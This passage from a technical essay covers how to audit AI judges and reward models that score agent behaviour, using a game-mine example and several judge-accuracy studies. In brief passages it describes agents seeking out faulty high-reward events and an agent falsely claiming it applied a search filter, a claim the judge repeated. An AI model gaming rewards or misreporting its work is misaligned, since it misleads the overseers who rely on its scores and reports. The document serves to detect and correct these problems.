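The most accurate judge that Sun and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.8, had a sensitivity of 91.1% and a specificity of 88.9%. If an untrained agent actually succeeded in 5% of its episodes, the judge would accept 0.05 × 0.911 + 0.95 × 0.111 = 15.1% of all episodes, and the formula would correct that figure to 5%.

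About 70% of the accepted episodes would still be failures, however, and the agent would be rewarded for each of them. Both methods correct an average, but the agent learns from individual scores. They help track the agent's real progress and decide when to intervene, but they don't repair the reward. They also assume that the labelled events come from the same policy as the rest, so labels from an earlier policy can't be used to correct the current policy's scores.

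### Finding a fault in one event out of a hundred

A random sample is a poor way to find a rare fault. If 1% of events are faulty, a sample of 200 has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of missing them all. Auditors would need to sample 299 events to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Faults that earn high rewards are the most urgent, because the agent will seek them out. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 events score above 0.9, and these include all 100 faulty events, such as kills of a troll that keeps coming back to life. One in five of the high-scoring events is faulty, so if the auditors draw 50 of their 200 events from this group, the chance of missing the fault is about 0.8⁵⁰, or roughly one in 70,000.

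The averages then need reweighting, since the sample contains far more high-scoring events than the agent's behaviour does. If the average error is +0.30 among the 50 high-scoring events and +0.05 among the other 150, the plain average is 0.11. The high-scoring events make up only 5% of the total, so the correct figure is

0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.06

Salience skew also gives refills scores that are too low, and an audit that samples only high scores would miss these errors. A low-scoring event that often comes before a delivery is a good one to audit.

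### What audits have found about current judges

Large audits of model judges have mostly tested their verdicts on whether a task succeeded, which is easier to settle than how much one event helped. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges, and none had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the recordings each judge accepted were failures. In one case, the agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket, and the judge described the purchase as complete. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed to have applied it, and the judge repeated the claim.

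Those judges date from 2024 and early 2025. In 2026, Sun and colleagues tested 27 newer judges on 1,019 recordings of agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89.7% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 69.7% on 284 hard cases, most of which human annotators had disagreed about. About 70% of those cases were failures, so a judge that marked every case a failure would have been about as accurate.

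The judges accepted failures three times as often as they rejected successes, and most of the failures they accepted were unfinished tasks. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions from the input changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5 to 7%. The judges therefore relied much more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. This is close to a preference for what is easily described, since the agent's account doesn't mention the steps it skipped. Neither study compared dramatic events with routine ones, so neither measures salience skew.

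In robotics, Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, using the same 1-to-5 scale of progress. GPT-5 was off by 0.811 points on average, but its error ranged from 0.283 on one set of recordings to 1.366 on another. Gemini 3 Pro's error averaged 0.851 and ranged from 0.37 to 1.491. An overall figure is a poor guide to how a judge will do on a particular robot, as the +0.10 in the mine was for trolls.

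These figures ignore direction, so a judge that always scores one point too high gets the same result as one that always scores one point too low. A test for skew needs the signed difference. Instead of rating blind, the annotators saw a proposed rating and confirmed or rejected it, which may have made them more likely to accept a doubtful one.

The same work gives the best evidence that accuracy in an audit predicts what an agent learns. In three simulated tasks, reward models with smaller errors led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers then trained a real robot arm on two tasks using three sources of reward.

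| Source of reward | Average error in the test | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Person | – | 75% | 90% |

Each success rate comes from 20 attempts, too few to be sure that the person's rewards beat RoboReward's. The gap between the two models is much clearer. The tasks were short, and Lee and colleagues leave longer tasks with several stages, where preparation matters most, to future work.

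### What forty labelled attempts can establish

A small audit can also guide a single design choice. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm partly on videos of attempts generated by a learned simulator. A fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 4B classified each of these attempts as a success or failure, and the robot learned only from those classified as successes. When asked for a plain yes or no, the model accepted too many failures, so the researchers required the probability of "yes" to be above 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 attempts they had labelled by hand.

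| What happened | Model's decision | Plain yes or no | "Yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Accepted | 15 | 10 |
| Success | Rejected | 7 | 12 |
| Failure | Accepted | 8 | 2 |
| Failure | Rejected | 10 | 16 |

The threshold only reduced the number of mistakes from 15 to 14, but it shifted them from false acceptances towards false rejections. The share of accepted attempts that were real successes rose from 65% to 83%, while the model now rejected more than half of all successes. That trade-off is reasonable when a simulator can easily produce more attempts. It would be worse if the rejected successes were mostly undramatic ones, and 12 cases are too few to tell.

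Only 18 of the 40 attempts were failures. The stricter rule accepted 2 of them, a false positive rate of 11% (95% interval about 1% to 35%), while the looser rule accepted 8, a rate of 44% (22% to 69%). There is little doubt about the direction of the change, since a stricter rule should accept fewer failures. But the sample is too small to show whether a threshold of 0.8 is better than 0.7 or 0.9, or whether it suits each of the five tasks, which had an average of eight labelled attempts each. Average success rose from 46.0% to 86.8% over two rounds of training, but the researchers didn't train a robot without the threshold, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from it.

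Guo and colleagues had a larger source of ground truth. A person had to reset the robot after each real attempt and recorded whether the attempt had succeeded, which gave 250 labels per round. They used the first round's labels to train the reward model. They could have used the second round's labels to check whether the model was still accurate on the improved policy, at least for real attempts.

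### When the auditors share the skew

People are prone to the availability heuristic that *CogBias* names, so auditors may overrate vivid events too. If the auditors in the mine value dramatic events at 0.75 when the events' true average is 0.40, the judge's 0.80 appears only 0.05 too high, and the judge passes the audit. Adding auditors with the same bias would only make the builder more confident in the wrong number.

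Studies of web agents show that careful annotators miss things, though they don't show whether dramatic behaviour is the reason. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 recordings that the experts for *AgentRewardBench* had labelled as successes, and judged eight to be failures. Part of the disagreement arises because the two groups defined success differently.

Auditors should therefore rely on outcome records over impressions. Before judging what the refill was worth, an auditor can note how much oil was left, how far away the depot was and whether the ore arrived. For a sample of events, the builder can find the true value by continuing from a saved state with and without the event. The builder can also measure the auditors' bias by including some of these events in the audit without identifying them. If the auditors overrate the dramatic ones by 0.3, their other ratings of dramatic events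 are probably too high.

Records can be wrong too. The official checks for the tasks that Lù and colleagues studied recognised only 55.9% of the successes that experts found. One check accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. The checks also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on WebArena, while the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead. In Motif's oracle task, the game's check was wrong. When a record and an auditor disagree, someone should find out why before either becomes the ground truth.

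### Effects that come after the clip ends

Refilling a lamp may not make a difference until 100 steps later. An auditor who watches 30 steps around each event will see a troll die and a lamp fill up, but not the delivery that the oil made possible. Short clips therefore introduce salience skew into the ground truth. Auditors need the record through the end of the episode, and also the records of later episodes for slow effects such as wear on a pick.

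Auditing only the episodes that have finished so far creates a different bias, because short episodes finish first. In Sun and colleagues' recordings, failed attempts were much longer than successful ones, so an early audit of similar agents would contain too many successes. The builder can avoid this by choosing the episodes when they start and waiting for all of them to finish.

Even the full record doesn't show what one refill contributed, because agents refill mostly when the oil is already low. Repeated runs from a saved state, with and without the refill, do show it, but auditing 200 events with 50 runs of each kind takes 20,000 runs. That is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a real robot, where the builder could instead skip some refills at random and compare the results.

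### Disagreement between auditors, and the cost of labels

People agree more about whether a task succeeded than about how well the agent carried it out. Rosset and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They found values of 0.53 to 0.57 for success and 0.36 to 0.45 for the quality of the work. Rating a single refill is closer to judging quality, so a builder should expect auditors to differ and should have two of them rate at least part of the sample.

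Averaging auditors' ratings can hide useful disagreements. If one auditor gives a lamp refill 0.1 and another gives it 0.9, they may be answering different questions, such as whether the lamp needed oil at that moment and whether lamps need oil at all. Sun and colleagues had three annotators label every recording. Two senior reviewers then discussed each recording the annotators disagreed on and dropped those with quality problems.

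Labelling with that much care took about 800 hours for 1,019 recordings, or roughly 47 minutes each, while Claude Opus 4.8 judged the whole set for about $100. In the mine, labelling 200 events at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours per audit. The game's logs provide event counts without any labelling, so the builder can watch those continuously and run a full audit when they change, for example when troll kills per episode have doubled.

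Adding more judges can't replace human labels. In *OSReward*, a majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because strong judges tend to fail on the same recordings. But at least one judge in the pool was right on about 99% of recordings, so when one judge was wrong, another usually gave a different verdict. Auditors can therefore spend most of their time on recordings where the judges disagree, as long as they also check a random sample of those where all the judges agree.
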